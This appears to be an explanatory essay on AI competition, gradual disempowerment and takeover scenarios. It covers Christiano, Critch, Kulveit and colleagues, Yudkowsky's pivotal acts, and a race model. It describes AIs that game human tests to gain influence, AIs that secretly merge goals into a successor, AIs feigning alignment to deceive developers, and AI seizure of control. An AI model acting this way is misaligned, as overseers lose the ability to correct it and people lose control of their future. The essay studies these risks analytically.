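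If they do, feedback may make things worse. When people give more power to systems that seem honest and helpful, seeming so becomes the best way to get power. Hendrycks's flatterers spread for much the same reason, but Christiano's systems can also study the test and adapt to it. Inspectors can catch these systems only while they understand more than the systems do. Once AIs are more sophisticated than people, the inspectors will have to be AIs as well, and those AIs may also seek influence.

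At first these systems would be useful and look harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears. Christiano worries that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see one large enough to make them act. Meanwhile society would come to depend on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. The influence-seekers would then have less reason to behave, because their position after a collapse would matter more than pleasing anyone before it. A war or a serious cyberattack could set off the collapse.

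The danger is that the systems could fail together. If ten essential services each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given week, all ten would fail at once about one week in 10²⁰. If they all ran on AIs that reacted to the same shock in the same way, they could all fail at once as often as one week in 100.

Christiano thinks fast progress makes these problems worse, but even a takeoff lasting several years frightens him. In a very fast takeoff, he expects the same basic problems to occur inside one laboratory instead of across the economy. The extra years of a gradual takeoff help mainly if people use them to build tests that the systems can't game. Rivals make that harder. In the first part of the essay, Christiano predicts that any state that slows down will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

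### Companies that nobody steers

Christiano locates the danger in the goals of particular AI systems. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that correcting or shutting down particular AIs or companies may not be enough. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member not to come.

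In his main story, software companies sell AI tools that help managers run their firms. The tools work so well that firms without them fall behind, and soon AIs make most decisions. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. People receive cheap goods, so competition authorities, which look for harm to consumers, have no case to bring. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the firms too much to stop them, and the firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

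Critch then changes the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the automated firms. Those countries' economies boom, and the stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose importance. Bostrom's single country with a tax on outsourcing has the same problem. All the versions end the same way because competitive pressure keeps replacing slower methods of production, including human labor, with faster ones.

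He recommends that developers give AIs strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and that governments and companies reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He thinks both are arguably necessary, though he admits that more work is needed to determine what level is tolerable.

Critch's story needs misalignment as well as competition. A company with an aligned AI would also automate everything and trade just as fast, but it would hand the profits to its shareholders, who need farmland and oxygen, so it is hard to see when it would turn against them. In the story, the firms' real objectives are opaque because developers tuned the AIs for productive business and never established what goals the AIs had. Any firm that stops to check falls behind its competitors. Aligned firms could still harm people who own no shares, and they could ruin the air, which no single firm has enough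 reason to protect.

Critch says processes like this can arise at any speed. In one of his fast stories, two countries set up automatic systems to detect an attack and retaliate, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In another, automated trading organisations do business with almost every major company within 150 days. In the second year, some of these organisations build factories that each produce five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week if none shut down.

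He sees some value in slowness, since a slow war leaves more chances to make peace. But he suspects that self-copying factories are more likely with several competitors than with one, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest. Unlike Alexander's argument about a race, this is a selection argument, and a slower takeoff addresses it only if somebody uses the time to change the terms of competition.

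### One leader or several

Critch sorts takeoffs by speed and by whether there is one superpower or several, and writes only about the cases with several. In the table, those who want to slow development worry mainly about haste and loss of control, while those who want a careful winner worry mainly about endless competition.

| Takeoff | Fear of those who want to slow down | Fear of those who want a careful winner |
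|---|---|---|
| Gradual, one leader | A monopoly becomes permanent, and nobody outside it can correct its mistakes | The leader loses its lead through leaks and copying before it can use it |
| Gradual, several leaders | Each relaxes its rules to keep up, and people come to depend on systems they can't check | Nobody is strong enough to end the competition, and careful actors slowly lose their share |
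| Fast, one leader | An untested AI takes control, with no second chance | The leader turns out to be Dr. Amoral or a dictator |
| Fast, several leaders | Automated systems start a war or an economic race before anyone can negotiate | The leaders finish almost level, so each cuts corners and none can impose a rule |

Millidge, for one, prefers a plurality of AIs to a monopoly, so he would dispute some of the fears in the second row.

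*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios by the Centre for Future Generations, uses nearly the same two divisions, and one of its endings shows how a world can move from several leaders to one. American and Chinese developers race to automate their research, and the resulting AIs secretly have conflicting goals. To avoid open war, the AIs negotiate and build a single successor whose goals are a weighted compromise between theirs. The successor then replaces them all. This ends the competition among AIs, as Bostrom hoped might happen, but without any human choosing the winner.

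The number of leaders can also fall without a fast takeoff. In another CFG scenario, where AI improves but still needs human oversight, five American firms come to control AI so completely that Europe can't do without them. Three of them lobby against European regulation by threatening to withdraw.

### A single joint project

Merging the rivals might preserve the feedback of a gradual takeoff without the long competition. OpenAI's charter has a small version of this idea: late in the development of AGI, the company promises to help other organisations make progress on safety instead of racing them. Larger versions would pool the work of several governments. In Kokotajlo's later plan, *AI 2040*, which he discussed with Lawfare, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither needs to race.

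A joint project first has to deal with whoever stays outside it. Suppose the project starts six months ahead of an outsider when capability doubles every four months. If it then slows to one doubling every eight months to allow for testing, while the outsider keeps its pace, its lead is gone after a year. If chip restrictions slow the outsider to one doubling every six months, the lead lasts three years. So a project can have a gradual takeoff without rivals only if it can also slow down everybody else, and then it is close to being a singleton. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo described a successful coalition as just another project, which might itself gain a decisive strategic advantage. He imagined that a project with aligned AI might choose not to take over the world and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

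He also expected research coalitions to be harder to hold together than trade coalitions, because progress in AI depends on a few talented people talking face to face. CFG's scenarios describe other ways such an effort could go wrong. In one, governments react to two alarming incidents by starting joint safety research and planning a global monitoring agency. One version ends with a licensing system that makes AI safe and widely useful but lets a few licensed firms control the market. In the other, trust breaks down and AI safety becomes a new source of conflict between the great powers. In a different ending, the European Union enforces an agreement between the United States and China. The Europeans argue that they can't monitor what they don't understand, and they become a third competitor by obtaining advanced AI of their own.

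Merging the rivals into one project wouldn't remove selection inside it either. Its researchers would still try out many systems and keep those that scored well, which is how influence-seekers arise in Christiano's account. However, the project could discard a high-scoring system that looked suspicious, since no competitor would be ready to sell a similar one.

Small leads would make a joint project easier to agree on, though in most of these arguments they are a drawback of a gradual takeoff. If two equal rivals are in a race with a 20% chance of ending in disaster for both, each has a 40% chance of winning, so each does better with an equal share in a joint project. If one of them is far enough ahead to win 80% of the races that don't end in disaster, it has a 64% chance of winning and will refuse an equal share. The weaker side has only a 16% chance, so it should accept a smaller share,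 but it would have to trust a partner that could probably win without it.

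## Gradual disempowerment: slowing down so that institutions can keep up

A gradual takeoff would leave companies and countries competing for years, and in that time AI could take over most human work without any system seizing power or disobeying its owner. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this alone could make humanity permanently lose its influence over the future.

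Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, to some extent, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a bigger reason is that none of these systems can run without people. A government that starves its farmers, or a company that nobody will work for, soon gets into trouble. This protection is easy to overlook because no country has ever been able to do without its population.

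Selection in this account acts mainly on institutions. Firms and governments that keep people in charge are slower and spend more, so those that don't outcompete them. Critch's automated companies are one example. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to states and culture, and their version holds even if every AI does what its owner asked.

### How people lose their leverage

American workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. So the people who make most goods also decide, by what they buy, which goods get made. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to do more complicated work, but AI might take over the complicated work too.

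The competitive pressure that Critch and Hendrycks describe would affect even firms that want to keep their staff, like the hammer maker in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, whose owner has known the workers' families for years. Taxes and regulation add to this pressure, because an employer must pay payroll taxes and obey minimum-wage laws for a person but not for an AI agent. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make skilled workers scarce before AI was good enough to replace them.

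Owners could also lose control, like Hendrycks's chief executive, whose job is largely nominal. *The Silent Consensus*, a Hyperdimensional essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, adds that if this happened throughout the economy, markets might come to serve machines' demands as much as people's.

People might not notice the loss, because they could be getting richer. Suppose their spending initially makes up the whole economy and grows by 3% a year while the economy grows by 30%. After ten years people are 34% richer, but their spending is less than a tenth of the total. After twenty years they are 81% richer, but their spending is less than a hundredth of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if automated businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford some necessities.

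Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. This need gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police could ignore its citizens much more easily.

Oil states are the closest existing case. Kulveit told CBS News that they tend to be authoritarian because they don't depend on most of their citizens for taxes. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI tokens, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on citizens while keeping political power to themselves. Oil states are therefore better evidence that people would lose their political influence than that they would go hungry. Norway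 is an encouraging exception because it was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is. It also kept taxing its workers, so it isn't a clean test, but it suggests that institutions built before a windfall can survive it.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, described a further pressure on governments in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If people lived on a universal basic income, they could get richer only by lobbying for bigger payments, and they would have plenty of time to do it. Governments that found ways to reduce their citizens' influence might be more stable than those that didn't.

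Culture is the part of the thesis closest to natural selection. Ideas and customs spread from person to person. Some, like recipes, help the people who hold them, while others spread at their expense. A custom that ruined its community tended to disappear along with it. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. If AIs produce ideas and pass them on to one another, an idea could keep spreading even if it did people great harm.

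Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, would then act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because language models reproduce it easily.

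### Why the systems may not correct one another

A failure in one system can spread to the systems that might have corrected it. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but companies can also influence both. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and attitudes to smoking, and AI companies could do the same.

Remedies can also move the problem instead of solving it. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everybody an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Voters could demand more direct power over the state, but that would also give more influence to whoever shaped public opinion, including AIs.

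Gradual disempowerment could start well before AI fully replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will first compete with teams of people working with AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, but the assistants distort the values expressed in their work, economically and culturally important work drifts away from human values while humans are still doing it. Governments may be slow to react. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), officials send emergency relief to visibly collapsing industries but don't notice that people's role in the economy keeps shrinking.

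### Remedies, and whether they include a pause

Kulveit and colleagues first want to measure the problem, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AIs make and how complicated laws have become. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, suggests in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that organisations track how often people override an AI's recommendation and how much time they have to decide. Even these figures could mislead if an AI chooses the options that people see, which Boudreaux calls "agenda control". A committee could then vote freely on everything put to it and still not be in charge.

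Other proposals would have governments limit AI directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, barring AIs from owning property and taxing the income they generate. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly "stopgaps". The more a limit costs firms, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that adopts it alone will fall behind, as in Bostrom's example of a tax on outsourcing. Kulveit and colleagues put more hope in strengthening people's influence, through faster democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for each person's interests, but they concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

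The paper recommends "carefully moderating the growth of influence from AI", which concerns what AIs may decide and own, but it does not call for a pause or slowdown in AI development. Some of its co-authors have since gone further. David Krueger founded an organisation called Evitable, and according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* he wants "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities" and has suggested that the most robust method would be to stop making advanced AI chips. In a statement published by Imagining the Digital Future, a co-author calls an international ban the main action needed to prevent human extinction. Duvenaud is more cautious. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody should do anything very costly on his word alone, especially if it would damage liberal institutions.

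### The case for slowing down

The paper doesn't argue for slowing down, but its reasoning supports it. People can demand protection now because employers need their work and governments need their taxes. The institutions that would protect them without that leverage mostly don't exist yet, so people have to create them while they still have it. Slower AI development would make the leverage last longer. Duvenaud accepts most of this when he says that governance, forecasting and coordination must improve before people lose power in practice, and *Position* says much the same about its tax.

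| Missing institution | Why it takes time | Why it gets harder later |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable measures of human influence | Statisticians need years of figures to see a trend | AIs produce many of the figures, and fewer people can check them |
| Taxes or ownership rules that give everybody a share of AI income | Legislators must define that income and stop companies from moving it abroad | The state no longer needs the people it pays |
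| Rules that reserve some decisions for people | Regulators must hire inspectors, and courts must settle what counts as a real human decision | Firms no longer employ anyone able to make the decisions |
| Agreements that stop countries from undercutting one another | Governments must settle on limits and learn to check compliance | The countries with the fewest limits have become the richest |

The money available to oppose new rules also grows with the industry. Suppose a rule would cost AI companies 10% of their revenue, and they would spend 1% of that loss each year fighting it. They would spend $50 million a year if their revenue were $50 billion, and $5 billion a year if it were $5 trillion. By then, voters would also have less to bargain with.

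AI agents may also gain human allies. Duvenaud expects some people who are doing badly in the old economy to campaign for the rights of their AI companions. He can imagine a time when asking for special protection for humans is seen as prejudice.

### Thirteen years and twenty-five

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Thirteen years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took force in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic bomb.

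AI has been changing much faster than that. At the UK AI Security Institute's 4.2-month doubling time for cyber tasks, 13 years would contain 37 doublings. Nobody knows what that would mean, or whether the trend could last anywhere near so long. It is more useful to ask how much slower AI would have to develop. If an institution takes Y years to build, capability doubles every T years, and people can go through n more doublings before they lose their leverage, development must slow by a factor of

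Y / (nT)

If n is 5, which is only a guess, and T is 0.35 years (4.2 months), AI would have to develop 7.4 times more slowly to leave time for an institution that took as long to build as the ozone treaty, and 14 times more slowly for one that took as long as the nuclear treaty. If governments could build the institution in three years, a factor of 1.7 would be enough. The case for slowing therefore depends as much on the speed of governments as on the speed of AI progress.

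The two treaties also suggest that time alone doesn't produce institutions. Governments signed the ozone treaty two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By then chemical companies knew substitutes were feasible, and only a limited number of firms made CFCs. The nuclear treaty came after five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and it let all five keep them. It has probably helped keep the number of nuclear states small, but an AI treaty that came as late might bind everybody except the countries and companies that mattered most.

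A shock can make institutions act much faster. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on most nuclear tests ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but their negotiators had already been discussing one for years. A slowdown would be most valuable if people used it to prepare in this way, so that a draft agreement was ready when governments became willing to sign.

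Gradual disempowerment may never produce the shock. It has no equivalent of the ozone hole, and most steps toward it look like convenience or higher profits. Mass unemployment might be the exception because voters would notice it, but workers who have lost their jobs can't strike.

Delay could also give institutions less time than it seems to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A pause in training would interrupt it, but firms could still replace staff with the models they already had. Suppose a treaty takes 13 years to arrive, and the share of income going to workers starts at 60% and halves every five years. The share would be about 10% by then. If a slowdown stretched each halving to 15 years, it would be about 33%. Workers would keep far more of their bargaining power, but they would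 still lose nearly half of it before the treaty arrived.

Actual plans for a slowdown may preserve little paid work. In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours episode on the plan in *AI 2040*, Rodriguez and Cox say that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s even if governments carried out the plan. If people's leverage at work protects them, limits on replacing workers with AI would protect them more than limits on training AI.

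### Would aligned AIs look after their owners?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this process would disempower everyone unless the AIs were misaligned. People own the companies, so the income that stops going to workers should go to shareholders, and superhuman AIs could invest it for them. If AIs earned wages, competition among copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Many people might lose their influence, but a small number would become extremely powerful. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

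Defenders of the thesis reply that ownership may not bring control. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over it. Most people also own little capital, and those who own capital will depend on the state to protect it. Someone who lives entirely on investments could lose everything and have no wages with which to rebuild their savings. The royal example can also count against the defenders, since English kings lost their power through open conflict, in which Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown. If owners lose control in a similar way, it will look more like a conventional AI takeover, and people may get some warning.

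Davidson also expects AI advisers to warn their users. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and he sees little reason why they would all keep competing until they became irrelevant while truthful superintelligent assistants were telling them what would happen. Duvenaud agrees that good advice is the biggest reason for hope. But he notes that people have seen wars coming and still failed to prevent them, and that giving every video producer an aligned AI wouldn't stop the market from rewarding clickbait. Governments might also keep the best AI advisers for themselves and allow citizens only versions that refuse to help organise an effective protest.

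Davidson's own attempt to strengthen the thesis relies on selection among people. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others adapting their models. Many customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks. Customers who insist on truthful AIs use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. These AIs don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned. He suspects that this partial alignment wouldn't last, because millions of AIs would be working on alignment and would either solve it or prove to be seriously misaligned.

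If aligned AIs would mostly protect people, gradual disempowerment is a weaker reason to slow down. Davidson goes further and suggests leaving most of the work until the problems appear, arguing that they will arrive gradually and that better AI will help to solve them. That is sensible only if people can still reverse what has happened by then. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both influence and any realistic means of getting it back, and notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. Governments could check this as they go, for example by testing whether a tax authority can switch off its AI for a month and still collect taxes. An authority that fails this test has gone beyond delegating the task and started to lose the means of taking it back.

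### Could AI build the institutions faster?

A pause might hold back tools that would help governments act faster. Duvenaud is helping train a language model only on text written before 1930, so that researchers can ask it to predict the headlines of 1940, see which forecasting methods work, and then potentially use those methods with current models. He most wants forecasts of what would happen if governments did or didn't adopt a policy, because rivals might accept a warning from a neutral forecaster that they wouldn't accept from each other. The project is small, and keeping later text out of the training data has been difficult.

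How much time such tools save depends on which parts of the work they speed up. Suppose 40% of the 13 years behind the ozone treaty went on research and drafting, and AI makes those parts ten times faster. The total falls to about eight years, because elections, ratification and building trust take as long as before. Under the formula above, AI would still have to develop about 4.8 times more slowly. Companies that oppose a treaty could use AI too, and less of their lobbying has to wait for elections. So AI can reduce the slowdown needed, but probably can't remove the need for one. Governments could also favour forecasting and negotiating tools while limiting the agents that replace officials, which a general pause wouldn't do.

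### Whether the loss would be bad

In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asks whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good. The aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because aristocrats could take jobs and vote like everybody else, whereas humans might have nothing to offer an economy of AIs.

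Duvenaud's estimate depends heavily on this question. He sees a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100, and he counts a world where interesting successors have replaced humanity as a loss. If he thought a flourishing competition among such successors was valuable in itself, his estimate would be 5% to 10%. The remaining danger would be a single stable power with bad values, which institutions strong enough to stop competition could create.

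Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. He thinks refusing to hand over control to such an AI could be a grave mistake.

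## Building an aligned superintelligence first to end the competition

A slowdown helps only if governments use the time to restrain competition. Some people who expect governments to fail at this want a careful developer to build an aligned superintelligence as soon as possible and use it to end the competition. Three writers supplied most of the ideas behind this plan, though none of them told developers to hurry. Scott Alexander argued that only something above all the competitors could protect human values, Nick Bostrom described how one developer might get that far ahead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky described what its AI would then have to do.

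### Alexander's Gardener

In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander uses the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice, taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for a pattern of competition. One competitor gives up something valuable to gain an edge, the others have to give it up too, and they all end up level again but without it. He imagines rats who live on an island with plenty of food and spend their leisure on art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Some rats then abandon art to search for food, and fewer of them starve. After some generations no rat makes art, although none of them wanted that.

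Alexander gives four reasons why human life has mostly avoided this. We sometimes have more resources than we can use. Bodies have limits, so a slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Companies and politicians have to please customers and voters. People coordinate through laws, customs, guilds and religions. He expects technology to weaken all four. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers well enough to keep them, but only until someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply.

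Alexander also gives a case in which selection fails. Some members of Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families, calculated that they could grow from 2% of the population to half of it within three generations if they averaged eight children and everyone else averaged two. The arithmetic is right, but by their own account 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate only 1.6 of the eight children stay, and the movement shrinks by a fifth each generation. Copies of an AI have no such tendency, and Alexander says we would be in serious trouble if sects could copy and paste themselves.

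Like Bostrom, Alexander thinks no country can escape the competition alone. He concludes that human values can survive only under a "Gardener" over the whole universe, a superintelligence that shares those values. His hope depends on a fast takeoff. He thinks we would be doomed if several AIs improved themselves at the same time, but that one AI that got far enough ahead could permanently suppress every competitor.

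Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. That may be true among neighbours, who can shun a cheat. But if kindness lowers a group's growth rate by 0.05 a year and nobody punishes the unkind, an unkind 1% grows to equal the rest in about 92 years. Robin Hanson instead defends competition in *Earth*, on Overcoming Bias, arguing that large-scale competition has so far been the only robust cure for societies that decay from within.

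### A decisive advantage and a decisive act

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* explains how one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Wu's 2022 student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, sets out the steps of the argument and disputes several of them. The argument is that human organisations become less efficient as they grow, because employees pursue their own interests and managers can't watch them all. An AI whose parts all have the same goal could expand without this loss. It could also keep its methods secret, since no part would have a reason to leak them, and rivals who discovered them anyway would need time to adopt them. In a fast takeoff, these delays might be long enough for the leader to disable the competing projects.

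Bostrom also expects an AI to be more willing than a government to use such a lead. Governments hold back because they are divided or unsure, or because more power would do little to further their goals. These reasons might not apply to an AI.

Wu replies that rivals only need a way to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to develop than the means to dominate. It also takes time to turn a discovery into power. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and even then it didn't control the world. If research went fifty times as fast, those seven years would shrink to about seven weeks, but the rivals' countermeasures would also arrive sooner if their AIs were nearly as good.

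Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligence, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the leader would have to use its advantage quickly. The chips that train AI are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so he expects that two years after the first developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the leader builds a safe AI and leaves its competitors alone, one of them will build an unsafe AI. He concludes that the first aligned AI must perform a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

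His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on. He doesn't advocate this and chose it to slightly overstate how powerful the AI would need to be. He also argues that no mild pivotal act exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop a determined rival, who could end the world six months later.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns ordinary rivalry rather than selection, because a single careless developer is enough to cause the disaster. He also requires less of the winner than Alexander does. If companies needed five years to replace the burnt chips, the winner would have to burn chips again after five years or take permanent control. A pivotal act of this kind is a pause that one developer imposes on everyone else, and it ends long-run competition only if that developer becomes a singleton.

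### The case for haste, and who makes it

The argument for acceleration has three premises: competition will destroy most of what people value unless a power above all the competitors stops it, the first superintelligence could be such a power, and less careful developers will soon build one if careful developers don't. If all three are true, a careful developer who waits gives up the only chance to make the first superintelligence an aligned one.

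Alexander says in the essay that we are about to raise something to godlike power and that it might be on our side, but he doesn't say how fast anyone should work towards it. Bostrom describes what a leader could do without recommending that anybody try, and he earlier thought that a singleton formed before anyone gained a decisive lead could be fairer. Yudkowsky thought in 2022 that nobody was on course to align a superintelligence in time, and he now supports a halt to its development. He had already given the reasoning in his 2022 essay, where he wrote that voluntary restraint by the most powerful developers would only postpone the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. Someone who accepts his account of what an aligned AI must do, but expects the first attempt to fail, has good reason to want that stop.

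The people who do want an AI company to take control are mostly less well known. Andrew Critch wrote in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AGI companies should shut down their competitors by force. He added that the successful companies he had talked to, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, didn't seem to hold this view.

### A model of the race

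*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition between several teams to build the first powerful AI affects safety. The model also describes ordinary rivalry rather than selection, since no team copies another or passes anything on.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. The teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than taking fewer precautions does.

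Suppose the teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think this was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the races anyway, and in those it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

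s = μ / (en)

and the chance of disaster is then 1 − s. If μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions. The other cases need longer formulas, which give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
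| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every row of the table, five teams are more dangerous than two at either level of enmity. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and with five teams the winner is rarely weak.

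Knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous because teams use it to decide when to take risks. A team that learns it is weak has to cut corners to have any chance of winning. If everybody's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it chooses a safety level of only Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity between teams. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 and it has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Public test results may therefore make a close race between real developers more dangerous. They can also make it safer, because when enmity is low, teams that know their own strength sometimes take fewer risks if they know their rivals' strength too.

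Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity between them by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They acknowledge that secrecy, which their model often favours, makes it harder for teams to trust one another.

### What happens when a careful team joins

The formulas assume that every team reasons the same way. The same rules can also be used to calculate results for a team that refuses to compromise on safety, which Armstrong and colleagues don't do.

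In a race between two teams that know nothing about capability, with μ and e both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. Suppose a third team joins because it worries about the other two. If it behaves as they do, all three choose 0.33 and the risk rises to 67%. If it insists on complete safety, it wins only about 4% of the time. The other two respond to the extra competitor by lowering their safety slightly, to 0.48, and the risk is 49.9%, almost the same as without the third team.

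A careful team can do much better by replacing a racer. Suppose one of the two original teams becomes completely careful and its rival knows this. The rival then has less reason to cut corners and raises its safety to about 0.82. The careful team wins a third of the races, and the risk falls to 12%. If the rival doesn't know and stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one race in eight and the risk is still 44%. If the teams merge, there is no race and the risk is zero.

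A supporter of speed could fairly object that a careful team might have better researchers than its rivals, whereas the model gives every team the same odds. A team whose lead was at least as large as e could take every precaution and still win. How long a company or an alliance could hold such a lead is a separate question. The model also leaves out the possibility of stopping, and it assumes that the competition ends with the first success.

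Believing the argument for speed can make the race more dangerous. A team convinced that a rival's aligned AI would be as bad as a disaster has, by definition, an enmity of 1. In the table, two teams that know nothing about capability face no risk of disaster at an enmity of 0.5 and a 50% risk at an enmity of 1.

### Hurrying towards a single attempt

Yudkowsky's main reason for pessimism is that people must align a dangerous AI correctly on the first critical try. Developers can learn from weaker systems, but the lessons may not carry over to stronger ones. One problem that appears late is an AI that acts aligned to deceive its developers. If about half of the problems that superintelligence will bring appear after this one, they will first appear in systems that may already be deceiving their developers. Developers could try to provoke these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they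 would have to guess which ones to provoke.

He would settle for an AI that could perform a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. On this view, people mainly lack knowledge, so working faster without it would not help much.

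A supporter of racing can answer that delay doesn't provide a second try either, and that somebody else will make the first attempt. Suppose a careful developer that takes its time has a 20% chance of finishing first, and its AI would have an 80% chance of being aligned, compared with 30% for its rival's. The chance that the first superintelligence is aligned is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40%. If the careful developer races, its chance of finishing first rises to 60%, but its AI's chance of being aligned falls to 50%. The overall chance of an aligned first superintelligence rises to 42% if the rival doesn't speed up, but falls to 38% if the rival also hurries and its AI's chance of being aligned drops to 20%.

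### Who would hold the power

If the careful developer succeeds, it will have more power than anyone has ever had. Alexander compares such a ruler to a king, who has already won every competition and so does not need to sacrifice anything to win. Several of his readers replied that no king has been in that position, because kings depend on generals and officials and constantly compete to avoid being replaced. A ruler with a superintelligence might not need generals, which would make its rule more stable but also remove the people who could refuse a terrible order.

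The developer's leaders might be as careful as they claimed, but someone will eventually succeed them. If there were a 5% chance each decade that a bad leader took over and could never be removed, the chance of avoiding this would be about 60% over a century and 8% over five centuries. Alexander's Gardener avoids succession because the AI rules, with values that don't change, but any mistake in those values would also be permanent.

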